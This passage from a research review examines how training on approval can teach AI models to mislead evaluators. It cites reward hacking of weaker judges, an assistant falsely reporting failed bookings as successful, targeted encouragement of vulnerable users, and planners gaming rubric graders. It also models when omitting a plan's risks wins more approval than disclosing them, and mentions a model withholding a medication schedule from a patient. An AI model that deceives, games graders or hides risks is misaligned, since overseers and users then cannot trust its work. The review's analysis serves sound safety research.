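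The reported size of the effect has the least support. Chandna and colleagues believe that the faults inflated it, and their rerun gives no alternative estimate because no people judged the outputs. Studies that do not use the disputed code can help assess the first two claims, but they measure different things and so cannot be used to estimate the size of this effect.

### A weaker judge with the whole question

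*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can learn to mislead even when the evaluator has the essential information, contrary to one possible reading of the reanalysis. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes.

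The judge could see the whole problem and solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The model in training began slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Training on the approval of the hypothetical evaluator C likewise first improves a model and then damages it.

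The trained model began using authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. It also wrote comments as if it were the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The model exploited the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, as human raters usually do in RLHF. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made the problem appear sooner.

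Approval and correctness can therefore diverge even when no text is missing, if the judge is weaker than the model and training continues for long enough. The experiment involved no human evaluators, though, and people would probably not be fooled by a solution disguised as their own verdict. The experiments of Hosking and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone is more likely to mislead them.

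### Approval from users

An AI system's users can also supply the reward by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll, who co-led the study, is also one of the three critics of the reading experiment.

They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the training algorithm used the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The starting model had already had safety training and almost always behaved acceptably in most of the scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

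In one scenario, a user asks for help booking something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. It resembles Lang and colleagues' agent that hides error messages, except that the assistant reports on its own work in words.

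In another scenario, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. At first, all of them rewarded it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward it and made the rest prefer sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable minority from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while advising everyone else appropriately.

This kind of targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the starting model.

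Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference to the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

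These results show how readily training can find and exploit a weakness in its feedback, but not how common the weakness is, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but the reanalysis weakens that support.

They also give a reason why paid annotators may be harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves during a conversation. Evidence about user feedback is therefore not a substitute for evidence about standard RLHF.

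### The GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a case that involved real users and a commercial training process. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI was less certain about the cause. Besides adding the reward signal built from users' clicks, discussed earlier, it had changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and incorporated newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought they might have increased flattery together. Memory sometimes made flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

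OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before launch measured it. The company weighed some expert testers' unease against good test scores and a favourable trial with users, and chose to launch. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block future launches.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a capable developer about whether a model has improved. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no comparison that isolated the effect of the clicks. It also doesn't show that false answers became harder to detect. Users could have liked the flattery without believing anything new, and the problem was obvious enough that OpenAI began a full withdrawal within days.

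### Choosing replies that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) does measure the effect on accuracy, with real people. AI models tried to change the opinions of almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. An AI model then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the persuading models had made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

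The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose which one to send. With Llama 3.1 models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

By contrast, training the same models to imitate conversations that had been persuasive raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came with selection for persuasiveness, and further training does not always cause it.

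The number of claims a model made seemed to matter more to its persuasiveness than whether those claims were false. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Replies that the reward model scored higher tended to contain more claims, and models that gave more information often got a larger share of it wrong. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

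This fits the covariance rule: an evaluator who approves detailed answers may end up approving more errors without having any liking for errors.

The selection was also mild, since choosing the best of 12 replies can make any one reply at most 12 times as likely, while reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour much further. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately optimised for persuasion, and changing a political opinion is different from getting an answer approved as correct. Their results show that selecting replies for their effect on people can reduce accuracy, but selecting for the approval of ordinary annotators who are asked to reward accuracy might reduce it less or not at all.

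### Would evaluators catch up?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original human evaluation, so there is still no independent estimate of how much RLHF raises false approval. Such an estimate would need a policy with access to all the relevant material, a reward learned from ordinary annotators, and people to judge the policy's outputs before and after training.

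A repeat of the experiment might find a smaller effect if evaluators learned to distrust a misleading model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn this distrust. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before giving a final answer. The researchers decided in advance whether the assistant would argue for correct or incorrect answers in the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

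When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, an assistant persuaded them 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback a good record made an assistant no more persuasive than a bad one.

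The assistants followed instructions to argue for a given answer, so this experiment does not show what training would teach a model. Five short conversations also give people little time to notice a pattern. Still, the experiment suggests that practice alone will not make evaluators more reliable. They need to learn which of their approvals were mistakes, and an annotator who moves on to the next output may never find out.

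## How well plans can be judged before they are carried out

The reading questions and programming problems in the earlier experiments came with answers or tests. A plan usually has no answer key, because many plans could reach the same goal and nobody has tried this one yet. Its outcome is known only later and depends partly on luck and on whoever carries it out. A plan with a one-in-twenty chance of destroying data will usually go well, and an evaluator who approves twenty such plans has a 36% chance of seeing no sign of a mistake.

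Another difficulty is that nobody carries out rejected plans, so nobody sees whether they would have failed. Suppose an evaluator approves 60 of 100 plans, and 20 of those 60 fail. False trust is then 20 out of 60, or 33%. This record is not enough to calculate the false-approval rate, the share of bad plans that the evaluator approves, because that also depends on how many of the 40 rejected plans would have failed. If all 40 would have failed, the evaluator approved every good plan and a third of the bad ones. If none would have, it approved every bad plan and only half of the good ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

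To measure errors on plans properly, researchers therefore have to carry out plans whether or not evaluators liked them.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 research ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. All proposed new prompting techniques, which are ways of structuring requests to a language model.

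The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience. Each named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. The participants spent an average of 103 hours implementing their ideas and wrote short papers about the results. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each idea. The table shows average scores out of 10.

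| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution they scored lower on all four, although with so few ideas these final differences could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was statistically significant on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round could not easily explain the larger drop, because they would have marked down both groups.

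If we treat the later score as an idea's true value, reviewers had overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by about 1.9 points on average, and that of human ideas hardly at all. They may have relied on signs of quality that work reasonably well for proposals written by people but less well for those written by a model.

Ideas' scores before execution were also only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards in most cases. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem somewhat less exciting after execution. Some of this is probably noise, because each idea had only a few reviewers, which would weaken any correlation.

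The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work. One reviewer called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After execution, reviewers almost always discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and limited applicability, which they had almost entirely overlooked before execution.

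Reviewers also gave some ideas credit for work that was never done. The AI idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which one reviewer called a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the idea replaced the human raters with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas had a human evaluation dropped in this way, and none of the human ideas did. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

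The study did not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show whether training on approval made the AI ideas look better than they were. It also used an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may produce better ideas. Experts in the field made large errors when judging written proposals, and those errors favoured the AI ideas. This finding about reviewers is more likely to last than the results about the quality of AI ideas.

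### How often experts agree

Few researchers can spend 100 hours on each plan, so they usually compare evaluators with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

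The human figure applies only to unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

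Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Those confident judgments made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues used only confident judgments in which the two scores also differed by at least two points.

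Each label is therefore one confident person's preference. To estimate how well another expert would match these labels, the researchers randomly picked one of each proposal's two scores from people who had not discussed it with that person. Excluding ties, the preferred proposal had the higher score 77% of the time. A more common measure compares the label with the preference of someone who scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

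The recordings of the discussions show why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23%, they had different expectations, such as about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. An experiment could settle a disagreement about how well a technique works, but reading the proposal more carefully probably could not.

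Nobody carried out these proposals, so the labels measure agreement rather than correctness. If safety researchers share a tendency to overrate a certain kind of proposal, they will agree more often and the labels will look more reliable.

### AI models as judges of proposals

Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5 scored at the top of that range, and every other model tested fell within it. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

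The comparison with people is slightly uneven, because the researchers who set the labels had talked to a colleague and the models had not. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

Fable 5's accuracy also differed greatly between two kinds of pair. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall figure of 60% implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

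Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate. But this judge did worst at comparing plans for the same goal, and developers usually compare several such plans when they train a planner. If the expert labels are right, a planner trained on this judge's choices would produce worse plans while the judge's approval rose, as with the hypothetical evaluator C.

An AI judge's leniency can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts who also saw only the proposals. Under a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that the experts rated highly for soundness and about 95% of those they rated poorly. Under a harsher prompt, it accepted 74% of the highly rated proposals and 44% of the poorly rated ones. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 30, so the harsher judge would give a training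 algorithm a much more useful signal, but it would also reject about a quarter of the highly rated proposals.

### Training a planner on a rubric

Research plans have no answer key to grade them against, so *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses published papers instead. A language model reads each paper and writes several examples, each with a research goal, a rubric of features that a good plan must have, and a summary of the paper's own solution. A second model selects the best example from each paper and cuts its rubric to ten items. This process produced 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, with further sets from medicine and other sciences.

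The policy, a version of the Qwen3-30B model, sees only the goal and writes a plan. An unchanged copy of the same model grades the plan with the help of the rubric and the summary. For each rubric item, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines require, among other things, a specific solution, no overlooked flaws and an efficient use of money and effort. An item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty, and

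reward = satisfied items / all items − 1 if the plan breaks the required format.

A plan that satisfies six of ten items earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it exceeds 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is likely to touch on more rubric items, and AI judges tend to score longer text higher anyway.

The grader has information from a finished study that the planner lacks, which should make the grader harder to mislead. Even so, training appears to have led the planner to exploit weaknesses in the grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which the researchers think may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also rated later plans as more efficient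 in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues therefore used the planner from step 100 for their main results.

### Credit for restating the goal

A rubric can also reward a planner for repeating what it has been told. In one of the published examples, the goal is to find a method for improving the documentation of software tools that language models use, and the method should be "fully automated" and scalable to many tools. About half of the rubric's ten items test requirements already stated in the goal, including these two.

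Such items are useful because a plan that ignores a stated requirement is a bad plan. But claiming that a method will be automatic is easier than designing one that is, and a lenient grader may accept the claim in place of the design. The guideline requiring a specific solution makes this less likely, provided the grader applies it well.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets of this kind could be inferred from the question alone. A model could therefore raise its reward by paraphrasing the question, without any planning.

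They address this by writing the question from a paper's goal and background, and basing the criteria on its method and experiments. This reduced the share of criteria that could be inferred from the question to 3.7%, so a planner has to come up with something the question did not contain. The reward still depends on how a grader reads the plan. The criteria also come largely from one team's solution, so a different plan that would have worked equally well could score badly.

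### Better plans or more convincing ones

Goel and colleagues also had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The table shows how often the experts favoured the trained model's plan.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
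| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| More thorough and robust investigation | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts worked independently of the grader used in training, so their preference is good evidence that the planner had learned more than how to exploit that grader. The result for stated requirements is probably the most trustworthy, because a careful reader can check a plan against a list of requirements without carrying out the plan.

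Goel and colleagues used expert preferences to judge the plans instead of carrying them out, so their result is a prediction about research outcomes. They consider expert preferences a useful proxy for an AI system that assists human researchers, who can revise a plan before using it. They also acknowledge that the plans became more complicated after training, probably because the grader was poor at judging cost and effort.

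Two explanations fit these results. Training may have taught the model to design more rigorous studies, which take more work and so look less feasible. Or it may have taught the model to mention more checks and controls, which make a plan look rigorous whether or not they would improve the research or fit its budget. Experts who read the plans would give similar answers in either case, and the study has no measure of correctness that could show which explanation is right.

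The experts' average score rose by 0.6 points, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by three times that amount. Such an error would cancel out if it affected the original and trained models' plans equally, but if training increased the error by a third, that increase alone could account for the whole improvement.

Carrying out both plans for some of the goals would help distinguish the explanations. The expert comparisons took 225 hours, but at the pace of the participants who implemented the 43 research ideas, testing both plans for all 100 goals would take about 20,600 hours, and testing them for a random sample of ten goals would take about 2,000.

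## When leaving out a risk earns more approval than stating it

Unlike the answers in the earlier experiments, a risk disclosure counts against the plan that contains it. If evaluators approve a plan less often when they know its dangers, training on their approval may teach a planner to leave those dangers out.

Leaving out a risk can earn more approval even when evaluators judge well. An assertive tone is weak evidence of accuracy, so raters who prefer it are showing a bias, but an evaluator who learns that an update will erase every customer's name has a good reason to reject it. Correcting evaluators' biases would therefore not remove the incentive to hide the danger.

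### Ways to fail at disclosure

The database plan described earlier deletes a column of customer names and relies on a backup that the planner has not checked. The planner could describe the plan in several ways.

| Version | What the plan contains about the danger |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | "This update deletes every customer's name. I have not checked last night's backup." |
| Omission | Nothing |
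| Vagueness | "Changes to a database always carry some risk." |
| False reassurance | "Customer data will stay safe throughout." |
| Hedging everywhere | "The update should probably work, and the service may then restart normally." |

The disclosure states both the danger and what the planner does not know without hedging. The last version is full of hedges but mentions neither the names nor the backup. Evidence that raters penalise hedging therefore does not show that they penalise disclosure, and a model that learns to hedge more will not necessarily disclose more. Attaching the same caution to every step also does not help the evaluator tell dangerous plans from safe ones.

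When a plan leaves out a risk instead of giving false reassurance about it, an evaluator who reads only the plan has no statement to check and has to think of the risk unprompted.

### When omission pays

Suppose that an evaluator approves a plan with probability

- *d* if the plan states the risk,
- *u* if the plan omits the risk and the evaluator does not notice,
- *k* if the plan omits the risk and the evaluator catches the omission.

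If the evaluator catches omissions with probability *q*, leaving out the risk earns more approval than stating it when

(1 − q) × u + q × k > d.

As long as u is larger than k, this is the same as

q < (u − d) / (u − k).

Suppose an evaluator approves 80% of plans whose omission of a risk goes unnoticed (u = 0.8), 10% of those whose omission is caught (k = 0.1) and 60% of those that state the risk (d = 0.6). Omission then earns more approval than disclosure if the evaluator catches fewer than about 29% of omissions (q < 0.2/0.7). An evaluator who catches 20% approves 66% of the plans that leave out the risk and 60% of those that state it. With β at 5, as in the earlier examples, optimisation would multiply the odds of omission by exp(5 × 0.06), or about 1.35. If the evaluator never caught an omission, the odds would grow by a factor of about 2.7.

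The condition also applies to vagueness and false reassurance, with different values. A false reassurance might raise u to 0.9 because it settles the evaluator's doubts, and lower k to zero because evaluators dislike being lied to. It would then earn more approval than disclosure whenever q is below 33%, but q may be higher for a false statement than for an omission.

Leaving out a risk earns a plan no extra approval if evaluators are at least as likely to approve it with the risk stated, perhaps because they take the disclosure as a sign of care. Some scoring rules encourage this response. For example, Goel and colleagues gave their grader guidelines that counted overlooked flaws against a plan.

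The planner may also be able to remove the danger. A plan that renames the column properly has no deletion to report and could earn the full 80%, more than a plan that keeps the risk would earn by either stating or hiding it. The incentive to omit therefore matters most for dangers that are hard to remove and for gaps in knowledge that would take work to fill.

### Stricter evaluators

Making an evaluator stricter about stated risks can give a planner a reason to omit risks it previously had a reason to disclose. Suppose the evaluator becomes less willing to accept stated risks, so that d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and nothing else changes. The threshold rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. An evaluator who catches half of all omissions approves 45% of the plans that contain them, which is less than the 60% approval for disclosure under the lenient standard but more than the 30% under the strict one.

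This kind of strictness also does less for safety than it seems to. It widens the gap in approval between removing a danger and disclosing it from 20 percentage points to 50. But if the evaluator catches one omission in five, a planner that hides the danger still gets 66% approval. Removing the danger would raise that by only 14 points, however harshly the evaluator treats plans that disclose it.

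In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira made a related argument that a company's manager tells the board less if it is likely to use the information to monitor the manager more closely.

Strict evaluators may differ from lenient ones in other ways too. The table compares five evaluators.

| Evaluator | u | d | k | q | Approval if omitted | Approval if stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
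| Lenient | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% | 66% | 60% |
| Never approves after catching an omission | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Strict about stated risks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 66% | 30% |
| Strict about stated risks, catches more omissions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Strict about stated risks, distrusts silence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 26% | 30% |

Rejecting every plan with a known omission changes little while the evaluator catches so few omissions. If the evaluator catches three quarters of them, stating a risk earns more approval than leaving it out, even under the strict standard. The same is true if the evaluator catches no more omissions than before but approves only 30% of plans that mention no risks.

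Distrusting plans that mention no risks also penalizes safe plans. The plan that renames the column properly would also win approval only 30% of the time. Its planner could try to avoid suspicion by adding a vague warning about database changes, but so could a planner with something to hide. Lang and colleagues' suspicious evaluator similarly trained an agent to produce a long log that the evaluator did not want to read.

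The result also depends on whether the evaluator punishes a plan for having a risk or for hiding it. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose unfavourable information. In the model, this threat leads companies to withhold more of their good news, but a stricter legal environment can still be an efficient way to inform investors. Such a lawsuit requires somebody to discover what the company hid, so punishing omissions is most promising where they eventually come to light.

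### Why silence might give a planner away

A well-known argument in economics implies that readers should learn to distrust silence without being told to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum number, but may not lie.

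If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, and the seller can do no better than to reveal the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

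Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. The proof has three steps:

1. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will only choose another report if buyers then value the product at least as highly as they would if they knew all the data.
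2. Buyers understand his strategy, so their valuations are right on average.
3. If no valuation is too low and the average is right, no valuation can be too high either. Concealment therefore gains the salesman nothing.

Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". An evaluator with this attitude would treat a plan without a risk section as if it had the worst possible risks. In the omission condition, u would then fall below d for all but the most dangerous plans, so planners would disclose even if the evaluator never caught an omission.

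The argument depends on several premises that may not hold for plans. In Grossman's model, buyers can easily understand the seller's statements and can check them afterwards at no cost, for example by counting apples. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but nobody could readily verify it. A planner that knows more than its evaluator may have the same difficulty with a technical risk.

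The seller must also face a consequence after the sale that depends on the product's true quality. Where quality is too costly to describe or verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty then arouses suspicion, much like one who doesn't state the number of apples. A planner trained only on approval receives its reward before anyone carries out the plan, and that reward doesn't change if the plan later fails.

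Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". This is close to assuming that q is 100%, since a buyer who can verify the claim can detect any concealment. An evaluator who could verify the same claim about a plan would detect any known risk that was left out.

Even sceptical readers get an incomplete picture if they can take in only part of the information. Milgrom shows that if buyers can absorb only a fixed number of the available items, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always fills that quota with the most favourable ones. Buyers assume that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported, so the salesman does not fool them on average, but they do not learn how bad the missing items are. An evaluator with ten minutes to read a long plan is in a similar position, and the worst item may be the one that matters.

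### When the planner may not know

Buyers in the apple example know that the seller has counted the apples, but an evaluator usually does not know which risks a planner was aware of. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common reason full disclosure fails is that readers are uncertain how much evidence the other side has, and someone without evidence cannot prove that they have none. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this idea to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), and also lists the cost of disclosing as a reason for silence.

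In the apple example, suppose one seller in four has not counted the apples and cannot prove it. Every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers pay for the number they expect. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 33 apples now do best by saying nothing. They make up a quarter of all sellers and have about 17 apples on average. The sellers who did not count make up another quarter and have 50 on average, so buyers expect about 33 apples from a silent seller and pay for that many. A seller with 40 apples gains by saying so, but one with ten earns more by staying silent, because buyers cannot tell that seller from one who has not counted.

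A little uncertainty about whether sellers have counted their apples is enough to keep those with the fewest silent. Even if only one seller in a hundred has not counted, sellers with fewer than about nine apples still don't disclose the number. Buyers make no systematic mistake in either case, so concealment can persist even when readers are perfectly rational.

How much an evaluator should trust a plan that mentions no danger also depends on how often planners disclose the dangers they know about. Imagine 100 plans, of which 60 are safe, 30 contain a danger the planner knows about, and 10 contain a danger the planner doesn't know about. If planners disclose every danger they know about, 70 plans mention no danger, and 10 of those, or 14%, are dangerous. If planners disclose nothing, all 100 plans mention no danger, and 40% are dangerous. An evaluator who learned how much to trust such plans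 from a model that disclosed known dangers would trust them too much after training had made the model disclose less.

### Readers who trust silence

People are less sceptical than even the theory calls for. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment in which a sender with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

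The participants also stated what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld closely matched their beliefs about how receivers would act, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own stated beliefs, and many of them thought silence was better news than it was, so they apparently did not just forget to act on their suspicions.

In terms of the condition above, these receivers keep u high, and senders take advantage of it. A planner in training could do the same without accurate beliefs about its evaluator, because the reward would favour silence wherever silence won approval. The importance of feedback is consistent with what Jones and colleagues found about misleading assistants. Evaluators of plans may never learn that a failure came from a risk the planner knew about.

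The experiment tested people in a simple game where the kind of secret was known. It did not test AI judges, and it does not show how sceptical an experienced engineer would be about a migration plan.

### How often evaluators notice omissions

Whether leaving out a risk earns more approval depends heavily on q, and researchers have measured something similar for AI judges of other kinds of text. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared two ways of scoring omissions in medical advice. Six AI models answered questions in 60 scenarios, most designed so that the medically appropriate answer conflicted with the caution that safety training encourages.

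In the "structured evaluation", Claude Opus 4.6 checked each response against a physician's list of critical actions, then scored the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as an ordinary AI judge, with the same reference answers but a different scoring guide. Both models scored 767 responses. The structured evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 of them, and the judge gave 477 of those 551 (86.6%) a score of zero.

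In one scenario, a patient with ten days of anti-anxiety medication left asks how to taper off it. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a schedule in all five graded responses. It gave a psychiatrist one all five times, so it omitted the schedule for the patient even though it knew how to write one. The structured evaluation gave the responses to the patient an average harm score of 2.0 and those to the psychiatrist 0.2, while the judge scored all ten at zero.

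The judge caught 74 of 551 omissions, which would make q about 13% if taken at face value. With the lenient evaluator's other numbers, a planner would then earn 71% approval by omitting a risk and 60% by stating it.

However, the judge's scoring guide probably explains much of this result. It gives a zero to a response that offers the user a viable path to a solution, and at most 1 to a response that offers at least one concrete step the user could take. Referring the patient to an emergency department can meet that standard. Two physicians who scored 100 responses with the same guide agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that a better judge using the same guide would have the same blind spot.

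It is also unclear how many of the 551 omissions were harmful. The responses to the patient warned against stopping the medication suddenly and suggested several ways to find a prescriber, which some doctors might prefer to giving a schedule. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the structured scores, including those for its own responses, and only seven of the responses that the physicians scored also had a structured score. On those seven, the structured scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' scores averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Because the physicians used the judge's guide, this comparison cannot show which standard is right.

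*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) offers a more direct test, using clinical notes with planted errors. Researchers had eight versions of an AI judge assess both the flawed notes and clean versions of the same notes. A score of 0.5 means the judge did no better than a coin flip at telling the two apart. The eight versions scored between 0.792 and 0.944 when the error was added or altered content, but only between 0.500 and 0.634 when it was an omission.

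The best version was instructed to check for completeness as well as accuracy, gave a score instead of a yes or no, and combined eight attempts. It did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568). It scored 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, but only 0.526 when one of two original statements of it remained. A passing mention may therefore keep a judge from noticing that the fuller statement is missing.

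If a judge either notices the error or guesses, a score of *s* corresponds to a rough catch rate of 2*s* − 1. By this estimate, the best version catches about 27% of omissions overall and 37% of critical ones. For added or altered content, the eight versions range from 58% to 89%. If AI judges of plans behave similarly, training on their approval would discourage false reassurance much more strongly than omission.

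Judges can miss omissions even with the complete text in front of them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the missing items and lists few that are not missing. No model scored above 40% on proposed changes to software, the closest to a technical plan of the three kinds of document tested.

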